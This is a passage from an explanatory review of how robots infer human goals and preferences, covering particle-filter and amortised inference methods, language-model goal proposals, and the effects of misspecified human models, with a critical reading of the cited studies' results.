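The researchers tested the system on 12 people, nine of whom had a background in robotics. Participants steered an arm towards one of three pieces of stationery, and either kept one goal, switched once, or went back and forth, with a sound signalling when to switch. Standard shared autonomy shortened the task compared with steering alone, but it did not noticeably reduce disagreement between the directions of the person's and the robot's commands. When people went back and forth, disagreement was higher than without assistance. Making the arm resist or yield so that people could feel which goal the robot had inferred reduced disagreement significantly. Because both versions used the same filter, the study shows the value of communicating the robot's belief to people but doesn't measure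 how accurate that belief was.

### Particle filters and partial plans

A robot can update every probability exactly when the person is reaching for one of three objects on a table, but not when it must infer the person's plan, because even a small maze allows too many plans to list. A *particle filter* represents the belief by a limited number of weighted guesses, called particles. For each new observation, the filter moves every particle forward one step and multiplies its weight by the likelihood of the observation under that particle. When a few particles hold nearly all the weight, the filter *resamples*, copying the heavy particles and dropping the light ones. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles with that goal. Resampling can remove the last particle for a goal, and later evidence can't restore that goal unless the filter has a way to propose it again.

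*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a particle filter to infer the goals of people who plan only a little way ahead. It assumes that a person searches for a route until a randomly drawn budget of effort runs out, follows the partial plan they have found, and plans again when it ends or when something unexpected happens. Errors therefore come from the planning, whereas the noisily rational model assumes that people know the value of every action and sometimes fail to take the best one.

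The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm that explores the most promising states first. The noisy version explores a state s with probability proportional to

exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

where f(s, g) is the cost of reaching s plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and γ now sets the randomness of the search. This is the exponential rule again, applied to what the person considers instead of what they do. With the settings in the main experiments, the budget averages 38 states.

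The inference algorithm, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS), gives each particle a goal and a partial plan. When an observation arrives, a particle whose plan covers that moment follows the plan, and its weight falls if the plan leads somewhere the person didn't go. The algorithm calls the planner only when a particle's plan has run out, whereas a method based on Q-values has to solve the whole problem for every goal before it can begin.

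After resampling, SIPS can also propose changes to its particles, accepting or rejecting each one by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. One kind of change replaces a particle's goal with one close to the person's current position, which can bring back a goal the filter had dropped. The other replans from the point where a particle's plan diverged from the observed path.

### How a failed plan reveals its goal

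In one of the test mazes, an agent wants a blue gem that lies behind locked doors. It should first collect two keys at the bottom of the maze, but it uses the key it has on the nearest door and can no longer reach the gem. Under the excess-cost rule, the lowest-cost way to reach the gem now has infinite cost, so the rule gives the blue gem a probability of zero just when the agent has made its intention obvious.

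SIPS reaches the opposite conclusion because its planner ignores walls and doors when estimating the remaining distance. A short search for the blue gem therefore often ends at that nearest door, which looks like progress, while a short search for another gem seldom does. SIPS still divides its belief among three gems when the agent picks up its first key, drops the red one when the agent walks past the door leading to it, and settles on blue when the agent opens the wrong door.

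Eight people judged the agent's goal in ten such recordings, six of them with poor or failed plans. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with a Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning baseline that modelled actions as noisily rational. In one recording, the agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed, but the baseline still favoured the gem the agent had been approaching before. The baseline treats each action as separately noisy, so undoing the last few moves isn't very surprising. In SIPS, turning back is the start of a new plan, which is evidence about the goal. This was a pilot study with only eight participants, and like the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues, it measured how people interpret behaviour.

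### Accuracy and run time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two versions of the baseline, both of which compute a policy for each goal by value iteration on a sample of states. The ordinary version samples the states at random. The "oracle" version is given the states the agent will visit, so no robot could use it live, but it shows how well the baseline does when its planning succeeds. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after seeing a quarter and three quarters of the motion, and the average computing time per step. The four kinds of problem are driving a taxi passenger, finding a gem, spelling a word with blocks, and attacking a computer network.

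| Problem | Method | A quarter seen | Three quarters seen | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | SIPS | 53% | 67% | 2.6 |
| | Ordinary baseline | 33% | 92% | 0.2 |
| | Oracle baseline | 42% | 86% | 0.1 |
| Gems (3 goals) | SIPS | 74% | 74% | 0.9 |
| | Ordinary baseline | 33% | 33% | 154 |
| | Oracle baseline | 44% | 80% | 7.0 |
| Words (5 goals) | SIPS | 78% | 91% | 4.2 |
| | Ordinary baseline | 42% | 56% | 64 |
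| | Oracle baseline | 73% | 96% | 2.1 |
| Network (20 goals) | SIPS | 65% | 87% | 28 |
| | Ordinary baseline | 5% | 5% | 1,069 |
| | Oracle baseline | 94% | 100% | 6.0 |

SIPS easily beats the ordinary baseline in every problem except the taxi, which has only 125 states. But the baseline's accuracy of 33% with three gems and 5% with 20 attacks is no better than guessing, so it failed there because its planning never finished. Late in the motion, the oracle version ranks the true goal first more often than SIPS does in all four problems. The main advantage of SIPS is therefore that it needs less computation, though it also makes better early guesses in three of the problems.

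SIPS is also more confident. After three quarters of a network attack, it assigns the true goal an average probability of 87%, while the oracle baseline assigns it 53% despite always ranking it first. Part of this gap comes from the choice of β. The baseline uses β = 1, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.9. A reversible step in the wrong direction delays the goal by two steps, which lowers the action's value by at most 0.19, so the right step is only about 1.2 times as probable as the wrong one. A larger β would have made the baseline more confident without changing its planning.

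These results use ten particles per goal and none of the moves that bring back dropped goals, so they don't show how much those moves help. The agents also either followed the planning model that SIPS assumes or planned optimally. Five people then produced 30 recordings each. After seeing three quarters of a recording, SIPS ranked the person's true goal first in 79% of the gem problems and 73% of the word problems, which is encouraging because nobody knows what planner these people were using. The run times are less encouraging. Even after start-up, SIPS takes 0.7 to 6.6 seconds per step, which suits a household task with distinct stages better than a reach that takes one second.

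### Training a network to output the posterior

*Amortised inference* does most of its computation before the robot meets the person. The designer trains a neural network on many examples of behaviour, which then maps a new observation to an approximate posterior in one pass. Training is slow, but it doesn't have to be repeated for each new observation.

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, apply this to a robot car that meets another driver at an intersection. Each driver's best plan depends on the other's, so the researchers model the encounter as a game and look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of plans where neither driver could do better by changing only their own. The robot car doesn't know whether the other driver is going straight on or turning left. The problem of inferring this from how the other driver behaves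 is called an *inverse game*.

Their network is a *variational autoencoder*. An encoder takes the last 15 positions and headings, y, and outputs a Gaussian q(z | y) over 16 hidden numbers z. A decoder turns each sample of z into a destination, and a game solver works out how both cars would drive if that were the destination. Training adjusts the networks to maximise

E[log P(y | z)] − KL(q(z | y) ‖ P(z))

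The first term rewards destinations that reproduce the observed driving. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard Gaussian prior, which penalises the encoder for being more specific than the evidence requires. Because the decoder is nonlinear, one Gaussian over z can become two separate peaks over destinations, which a Gaussian fitted directly to the destination could not represent. The training recordings do not have to be labelled with the drivers' true destinations, and the network learns the prior over destinations from the same recordings.

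Training took about 14 hours on 560 simulated encounters. The game solver is needed only during training, so the finished network can draw 1,000 samples from the posterior in about 7 milliseconds.

The posterior can also correctly remain uncertain when behaviour reveals little about a driver's preference. In a second scenario, a car follows a slower one on a single-lane road. The follower's speed shows only that its driver wants to go at least that fast, and the network returns a broad, two-peaked posterior close to the prior. When the car in front is faster, the network returns a single sharp peak at the follower's preferred speed.

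### A full posterior or a single best estimate

Jain and colleagues used 1,500 simulated encounters at the intersection to compare a planner that used the whole posterior, grouped into two clusters, with planners that committed to one destination. The table covers the encounters in which the other car turned left. A "collision" means the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the true destination.

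| What the robot plans with | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Most probable destination | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting guess | 17.1% | 7.6% |
| Maximum likelihood, starting guess from the prior | 16.3% | 6.0% |
| Random draw from the prior | 17.8% | 7.6% |

The large difference is between the methods that use the learned posterior and those that don't. Before the other car reaches the intersection, both destinations explain its driving equally well, so the likelihood is almost flat and a method that maximises it picks a destination more or less arbitrarily. A robot using such a method did little better than one that ignored the other car's movements.

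The gain from keeping the full posterior is much smaller. The percentages in the first column are consistent with 129 encounters, so 0.8% would be a single collision. Those in the second are consistent with 580 encounters, which would mean five collisions against 13. When the other car went straight on, committing to the most probable destination was slightly more efficient, because the planner with the full posterior sometimes slowed down for a turn that the other car did not make. The other driver was also a program that solved the same kind of game as the robot's model, so these results describe a nearly ideal case.

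A camera can provide evidence about a person's goal before there is any movement to interpret. In a further simulation, colour stood in for turn signals, with blue cars always turning left and red cars always going straight on. When the other car turned left and arrived first, adding an image to the network's input reduced the collision rate from 1.6% to zero. However, an amortised posterior depends on its training examples, and a network that has learned such a rule will apply it with equal confidence on a road where colour is unrelated to a car's direction.

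### Goals that nobody listed

All these filters divide probability among goals, or kinds of goal, that a designer or a data set has supplied. In a kitchen, the list would have to include every dish a person might cook. Several recent systems use a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, to propose hypotheses, then weight them by how well they fit the person's behaviour. The systems differ in how close those weights come to a true likelihood.

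In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, a vision-language model takes one to three demonstrations and writes short Python programs, each of which turns a scene into goals, ordered subgoals and constraints, such as putting the utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A planner then scores each program, rejecting any that the demonstration violates and comparing the demonstrated plan with other plans that would also have satisfied the program. The vision-language model receives the scores and the reasons for any failures, and writes an improved set of programs.

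The score is also higher for more specific programs, provided they fit the demonstration. Suppose only one in 50 of the efficient ways of putting a mug on a coaster keeps it upright. If the person kept it upright, a program that requires this makes the demonstration 50 times as probable as one that doesn't. The system estimates such ratios by adding one requirement at a time and counting how many sampled motions already satisfy it. These estimates depend on how the planner samples, so the result is a substitute for the likelihood, though it keeps the likelihood's main components. The loop isn't a proper particle filter either, as the paper acknowledges, because nothing corrects for the vision-language model's bias towards some programs.

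With either one or three demonstrations, the system found the right program for three of four long tasks on a real arm. The resulting plans achieved the person's aim in new scenes 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the success rate after three demonstrations was 10%. This 47-point difference is larger than the advantage reported in the paper's abstract, which is 28 percentage points over its baselines. The physical robot succeeded less often than the plans because it missed or dropped objects. The system runs after the demonstration is over and keeps only its best program, so it doesn't yet track a person in the middle of a task.

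### Relevance scores in place of likelihoods

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents BALI, a system in which a robot takes turns with a cook who has stated a preference such as "something sweet and healthy". After each action, a language model lists plausible dishes, and a language model acting as a judge scores how well each one fits the preference and the actions so far. BALI uses these scores in place of the posterior.

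The judge's relevance scores have no fixed relation to probability. If the judge gives oatmeal a 4 and a parfait a 2, dividing by the total makes oatmeal 67% likely, but a judge using a different scale might give them 90 and 80, which would make oatmeal 53% likely. BALI also doesn't estimate how probable the person's actions would be if they wanted a parfait. It uses Bayes' rule only when deciding whether to ask a question, and even then it uses relevance scores in place of the probability of each answer.

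The researchers ran 967 simulated trials with 30 recipes that the robot didn't know in advance. The table shows the share of all time steps in which the robot's first choice of dish was right, and the number of unhelpful steps it took per meal.

| Method | First choice correct | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 49.8% | 11.8 |
| Bayesian inference from dialogue only | 56.7% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 4.9 |
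| BALI with questions, larger language model | 78.9% | 3.1 |

Combining actions with language greatly reduced the robot's mistakes but hardly improved its first guess over dialogue alone. Most of the reduction in mistakes came from asking questions, about two per meal. Ghose and colleagues report that with questions, the last wrong guess came within the first 7% of the interaction. This figure and the robot's reported accuracy can't both be right, since a robot that made no wrong guess after that point would be correct at least 93% of the time.

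The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. The real-world evidence consists of three trials in which members of the research group spoke their actions aloud. Each step took the robot 12 to 14 seconds.

### A filter whose list of goals changes

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model within the particle filter. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and each particle is a goal such as "open the oven". The language model proposes a new set of goals as the scene changes, which can include "put food in the oven" once the person has opened it. This replaces the fixed switching probability with one that depends on what has just happened.

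The system decides how many goals to keep by asking the language model many times in parallel. It groups proposals that mean the same thing and estimates how much of the range it has covered:

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed only once) / (all proposals)

If two of 40 proposals are goals that appeared only once, coverage is 95% and the system stops. It drops goals that appeared only once and gives each remaining goal a starting weight equal to its share of the proposals. Coverage measures how well the list captures the goals the language model would suggest, and those may not include what the person wants.

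Each joystick command then changes the weights through a similarity score:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β [cos(a, a_g) + 1])

Here a_g is the action the robot would take to help with goal g. If the person can push equally easily in every direction, the normaliser is the same for every goal, so the score is a probability distribution over directions. It still differs from the likelihoods of inverse planning because it assumes the person would do the task the way the robot would. Someone who approaches the oven door from the side opposite the robot's will seem not to want it open. The system also averages the joystick input over one second while updating continuously, so it counts each push many times.

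Two further rules guard against overconfidence. The first caps the probability of any goal at 95%, which works much like a switching probability. If there are two goals, one is at the cap, and each new move favours the other by three to one, the other goal overtakes after three moves. With more goals, one of them may hold all of the remaining 5%, leaving the others close to zero. Under the second rule, if the person's command points more than 90 degrees away from the action for every goal, the robot stops helping and the language model proposes new goals. A person heading for an unlisted object close to a listed one would not trigger this rule.

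Fu and colleagues tested the system on 12 people, six of whom had used robots before, and compared it with steering alone and two recent assistance systems. In the two scenes for which the robot had suitable skills, people succeeded more often and finished sooner than with either of the other assistance systems. Compared with steering alone, success and total time were similar, but people spent less of that time on the joystick, and 11 of the 12 preferred the new system. In a third scene, where the robot started without any skills, everybody succeeded by the third attempt, whereas people using one of the other assistance systems succeeded about 67% of the time. That system didn't get the same three attempts to learn from corrections. The robot identified objects by markers on them, so the study tested goal inference without the errors that a camera would add.

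## When the model of the person is wrong

A robot can only move probability between the hypotheses on its list, so it may grow more certain of one even when all of them are wrong. Suppose a pen lies on the table at (4, −3), but the designer listed only the cup at (2, 1.5) and the box at (6, 0). The person reaches straight for the pen. The table shows how much of a detour this path would be for each listed goal, and the probability the excess-cost rule assigns to the box. The calculation uses path length as the cost, β = 1 and equal priors.

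| Distance moved | Detour if the goal is the cup | Detour if the goal is the box | Probability of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 66% |
| 3 | 3.82 | 1.02 | 94% |
| 5 | 7.42 | 2.61 | 99% |

When the hand reaches the pen, the robot assigns a 99% probability to the box being the person's goal, even though going to the box by way of the pen adds 2.6 units to a six-unit trip. Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with each other, so the box can fit the movement badly and still get a high probability because the cup fits worse.

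A robot's model of a person is *misspecified* when it doesn't include the person's true goal or the true way they behave. The model may assume the wrong amount of noise in the person's behaviour, leave out the goal or feature they care about, compare their choice with options they never considered, or treat a systematic bias as random error.

### The wrong amount of noise

Suppose a person chooses five times between two motions, one of which is always better for them by one unit of reward. The robot doesn't know which. Each choice multiplies the robot's odds in favour of the chosen motion by e^β. Someone whose true β is 0.2 chooses the better motion only 55% of the time, so in about 41% of cases they choose the worse motion at least three times out of five. The table gives the probability the robot assigns to the person's true preference.

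| β the robot assumes | Erratic person, two of five choices right | Careful person, five of five right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 73% |
| 1 | 27% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.7% | over 99.9% |

If β is too low for the careful person, the robot is less certain than it should be but still favours the right answer. If β is too high for the erratic person, the robot becomes almost certain of the wrong answer once that person has made just one more wrong choice than right ones.

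Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, give a general reason for this asymmetry. If the person's choice falls short of the best option by Δ, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−βΔ), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also claim that when the person chooses optimally, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any β. Their proof omits the normaliser, and the claim is false in general. For example, if a person takes the better of two options, a reward that separates the options by 2 has a higher likelihood than a true reward that separates them by 1. But when the person picks the best of N options, the true reward does give that choice a probability of at least 1/N, whatever β the robot assumes, and this weaker result is enough to explain the asymmetry.

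To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues tell the person which reward to pursue and find the β that makes their behaviour most probable. In simulated gridworlds with 1,000 candidate rewards, they calibrated β on four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or decisions about when to stop the robot. With noisily rational people, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than a default of β = 1 when people were very noisy.

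The researchers then tested seven people, aged 21 to 58, on a similar gridworld. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, and slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost optimally. The gain was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. Simulations suggest this is because demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when people are careful but less informative when they are erratic, so a robot with the wrong β asks for the wrong kind. Seven people is a small sample, and the method requires an occasion when the robot already knows the person's goal.

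Without such an occasion, the robot has to infer carefulness and preferences together. Only the product of β and θ affects the noisily rational model, so the robot must first fix the overall size of θ. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) estimated both with a likelihood based on soft Q-values, treating β as a measure of expertise. They simulated people steering a mobile robot through five environments with preferred roads, slow zones and restricted areas.

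After 20 trips, joint inference estimated expertise (β) better than a method with the wrong preferences built in, and preferences better than a method with the wrong expertise. This comparison favours joint inference because the fixed values were always wrong, and the fixed β always came from a different level of expertise. The robot recognised the least expert people as novices but could not tell β = 0.1 from β = 0.2. Another 20 trips improved the joint estimate but not the estimate made with the wrong preferences. Joint inference did worse when the true values were missing from the robot's list.

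### A missing goal or feature

As in the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues, a low estimate of β can mean that something is missing from the model rather than that the person is careless. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use this as a warning signal. Their robot keeps a joint belief about θ and β:

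P(θ, β | ξ) ∝ P(θ, β) exp(−β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ, β)

If some θ explains the motion well, the posterior concentrates on that θ and on high values of β. If none does, a high β makes the motion very improbable under every θ, so the posterior shifts to low values of β. Behaviour is weak evidence about θ when β is low, so the robot learns almost nothing about θ, which is safer than choosing the least bad explanation.

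For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues calculated this posterior for 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They estimated Z from 1,500 trajectories, each optimised for randomly chosen weights, and acknowledged that this way of sampling has no theoretical justification. Twelve people then guided a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

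When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which was not one of the robot's features, the belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β, as intended. But with the person in a different position, some of the paths that avoided their body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to keep the cup away from the laptop.

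The table feature caused the opposite problem. The robot had the right feature, but a single demonstration often looked like a poor fit because most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole motion, so the best path was to drop to the table at once and stay there. Only the 12 demonstrations together identified the right weights clearly.

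### Estimating confidence from a push

A robot can't score a whole grid of θ and β while someone is pushing it. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate β first, from how efficiently the person pushed. Many different pushes u would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, and u* is the gentlest of them. The task cost is the same for all these pushes, so θ drops out and only the effort λ‖u‖² distinguishes them. Applying Laplace's method around u* gives

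P(u | Φ, β) ≈ exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)) √(β^k |H| / (2π)^k)

Here k is the number of values that describe a push, and H is the Hessian of the effort plus a penalty for pushes that would produce different features. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The estimate is inversely proportional to the wasted effort. With seven joints and λ = 1, a push that wastes 0.5 units gives β̂ = 7, and one that wastes 8 units gives about 0.44. If someone twists the arm to straighten a tilted cup and the robot's model includes only height, the robot registers a strong push that hardly changed the height, so β̂ is low. Without the square-root factor, the best estimate would be β = 0 for every push that wasted any effort.

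The robot then compares β̂ with values from earlier pushes that the researchers had labelled as explained or unexplained by its features. This gives a weight w between 0 and 1, which scales the usual correction update:

θ_new = θ_old − α w (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

When w is close to 1, the robot learns from the push as before, and when w is close to 0, it keeps its weights unchanged.

In recordings from another 12 people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). A further 12 people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, then corrected the arm as it learned, adjusting either the cup's height or its angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, learning more cautiously by estimating β led to significantly lower regret than learning fully from every push (p = 0.001). When the robot had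 the feature, the two methods did equally well (p = 0.9991).

Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new method. The paper gives p = 0.0046 for this, but the reported statistic, F(1,7) = 9.15, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. Participants did not think the robot understood them or completed the task better, which makes sense because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it the missing feature.

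Bobu and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their method to be that a robot may explain an input fairly well with the wrong hypothesis and treat the remaining mismatch as slight noise. Adding features makes this more likely, since a richer set of hypotheses will usually contain one that fits a single demonstration. Only varied data can expose the error, because a wrong hypothesis is unlikely to fit all of it. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a person who doesn't follow the noisily rational model.

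The same idea is useful when a robot only needs to stay out of someone's way. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have the robot adjust its confidence in its model of a pedestrian according to how probable the person's actions are under that model. If the actions are improbable, the robot predicts a wider range of places the person might go.

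Suppose the robot is certain of the person's goal and assigns equal probability to β = 5 and β = 0.5. At each step the person can take a good heading or one that gains 0.3 units less progress. The robot initially predicts the good heading with a probability of 68%. After the person takes the poorer heading twice, the probability that β is 0.5 rises to 87%, and the predicted probability of the good heading falls to 58%. If the person is walking to a place the robot doesn't know about, the robot won't discover where that is, but it will rely less on a path the person isn't taking. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) applies hardware acceleration to this kind of prediction.

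### Options the person never considered

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and never notices the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses this example to show that a robot can include the right reward among those it considers, and have the right β, but still be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Discounting similar options, as LESS does, doesn't help if the person never saw them.

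This kind of error can reverse the inference. Suppose a person crossing a room notices only two routes, one over two wet patches and one over three, and takes the first. The robot considers it equally likely that each wet patch lowers the person's reward by one unit or raises it by one. With β = 1, the hypothesis the robot favours after seeing the choice depends on which routes it includes in its model of the person.

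| Wet patches on the routes the robot compares | Probability that the person dislikes wet patches |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3, as the person did | 73% |
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 27% |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 12% |

With the last list, the person seems to have picked the wettest route available, so the robot becomes fairly confident of the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues classify errors in the robot's list of the person's options by whether the list leaves options out, adds options, or does both, and by whether the best option was available to the person. They consider only cases in which the person's choice appears on the robot's list, because any other choice would reveal the mistake and the robot could fall back on a safe default. In four simulated gridworlds containing lava, they tested 24 pairs of lists for each kind of error. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration on their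 own list.

Robots whose lists left out options tended to be overconfident when the person had access to the best option, while robots whose lists only added options tended to be underconfident. The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong list usually didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The dangerous class was in the last row of the table, where the person lacks the best option and the robot's list both adds and omits options. Its worst regret was about ten times that of the classes that differed from it in only one respect.

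Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors are harmless on average. If the person would make the same choice from the true list of options as from the list the robot assumes, and the two lists are equally likely to be swapped, the expected regret is zero. Each case in which the wrong list does harm is balanced by an equally likely case, with the lists swapped, in which it does the same amount of good. Because the result averages over errors of omission and addition, it does not apply to a designer who always errs in the same direction.

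A realistic bias in the person can lead the robot to infer a badly wrong reward. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the route and considered only demonstrations that finished there, so they gave a long demonstration that crossed lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Its regret was 0.666, although its belief was also less certain than it would have been with the correct list of demonstrations.

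### Biases that repeat

Random errors tend to cancel as the robot sees more behaviour, but a bias pushes in the same direction each time, so more data can make the robot more confident in the wrong preference. In a gridworld example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a person looks no more than four steps ahead. They head for a reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away for them to see. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one.

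Chan and colleagues found that some biases make preferences easier to infer if the robot's model accounts for them. In random decision problems and a driving task, they compared robots given the correct type of bias with robots that always assumed noisy rationality with β = 10. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. However, a β of 10 is high, so some of that harm may come from the overconfidence that Ghosal and colleagues describe.

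Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a fitted β can compensate for a bias that the robot doesn't model. Fitting β reduced regret for simulated people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments, but not for those who were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. Regret was often much lower when the robot knew the actual bias. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting β hardly changed from one reward to another, so a value calibrated on known rewards also suited an unknown one. It varied more for optimists and pessimists. With extreme short-sightedness, the noisily rational model could match the behaviour closely under many different rewards, so a good fit did not guarantee that the robot had inferred the right one.

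Even unlimited data would not remove every error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses which mistakes in the model would still matter if the robot knew the person's whole policy. A wrong β would not matter in that case, because a robot that assumes half the true β infers a reward twice as large, and doubling a reward doesn't change which policies are better. Ghosal and colleagues did find that a wrong β caused harm, but their robot had few observations and a fixed list of rewards, so it couldn't rescale the reward to compensate.

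Assuming the wrong discount factor can make a robot misjudge what a person prefers. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose a snack now or a meal five steps away, and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step. The snack is then worth 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the meal. A robot that assumes a factor of 0.95 infers 77%, so it would bring two snacks instead of one meal, even though the person would rather have the meal.

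In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that even a very mildly misspecified model of the person can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Their *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses this problem together with the older one that several rewards can explain the same behaviour.

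In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identify assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, and they support this with simulated and human data. If those assumptions hold, gradually improving the model is worthwhile, even though it will never be perfect.

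The same bias can have a small or large effect on the inferred weight, depending on how much the motions differ in the feature. Suppose a person's true weight on a feature is 1, β is 1, and a bias adds one percentage point to the probability of the motion they prefer. If the two motions differ by 1 in that feature, the probability rises from 73.1% to 74.1%, and the robot infers a weight of 1.05. If they differ by only 0.01, the probability rises from 50.25% to 51.25%, and the robot infers a weight of 5. It is therefore much safer to learn from choices between motions that differ clearly in the feature.

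### Preferences or irrationality

These remedies all assume something about how people turn preferences into actions. One might hope that a robot could learn this as well, by looking for the simplest account of everything a person does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't. They assume that the robot already knows the person's policy perfectly, so the difficulty isn't a shortage of data. The argument has five steps:

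1. A policy is the product of a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skills and biases.
2. Any reward is compatible with any policy. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy is enough to make them fit, so behaviour alone rules out no reward.
3. Simplicity might rule out such artificial planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Together these two generate the policy, so their description can't be much shorter than a description of the policy itself.
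4. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because a short program can build them from the policy. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with the planner that ignores rewards. Another gives the person a reward for doing exactly what they do at each moment, with a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward. On this second account nobody ever makes a mistake.
5. A reasonable account of the person probably needs a longer program, because it also has to record which actions are mistakes. And for any reasonable account, there is another of similar length that reverses both the reward and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite of what we think and is consistently bad at getting it.

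Choosing by simplicity therefore favours the absurd accounts over the reasonable one and can't distinguish the reasonable one from its reverse. This could lead to serious mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if every reward remains possible, then whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward will be at least half of the maximum.

The noisily rational model allows the same reversal. Changing the signs of both β and θ leaves every probability the same, so someone who wants the cup and usually moves towards it looks identical to someone who hates the cup and usually does what is worst for them. Robots avoid the second conclusion because their designers require β to be zero or positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*, meaning that it cannot be derived from observation alone.

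The length of a program depends on the programming language, which weakens the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could devise a language in which the reasonable account is the shortest. They claim only that this won't happen in a "reasonable" language. Nobody has defined that term precisely, so steps 4 and 5 are less rigorous than step 2.

A broader objection is that the argument seems to count equally against simplicity in physics, where it appears to work well, because the history of the universe can also be described with trivial laws and an enormous list of initial conditions. Perhaps the shortest description of human behaviour likewise contains something close to real preferences and real planning, and the absurd pairs merely relabel it. But while a physicist can make the same predictions however the description is divided between laws and conditions, a robot meant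 to help has to identify which part is the preference, because it should act on that part.

One might also doubt that people have a reward function in their heads. If they don't, favouring simpler explanations cannot uncover one, and somebody still has to decide which parts of a person's behaviour the robot should serve.

In practice, modest assumptions help a great deal. Researchers who tell participants what to aim for, as Ghosal and colleagues did, know the reward and can study the planner. Their results apply to ordinary life only if people follow the instructions and plan the same way for their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that humans share normative assumptions that designers could build into a robot. The assumption that people tend to move towards what they want is hardly controversial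 for a hand reaching across a table. It is much harder to find an assumption that settles whether someone who takes the slower route to work every day likes that route or has never thought to change it.

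## Acting on an uncertain belief

A robot that gives the box a 60% chance of being the person's goal still has to decide how to move. It can wait until one goal is likely enough and then help with that goal, which researchers call *predict-then-act*. It can mix the person's command with its own, giving its own more weight as it becomes more confident. Or it can choose the action with the lowest expected loss over all the goals.

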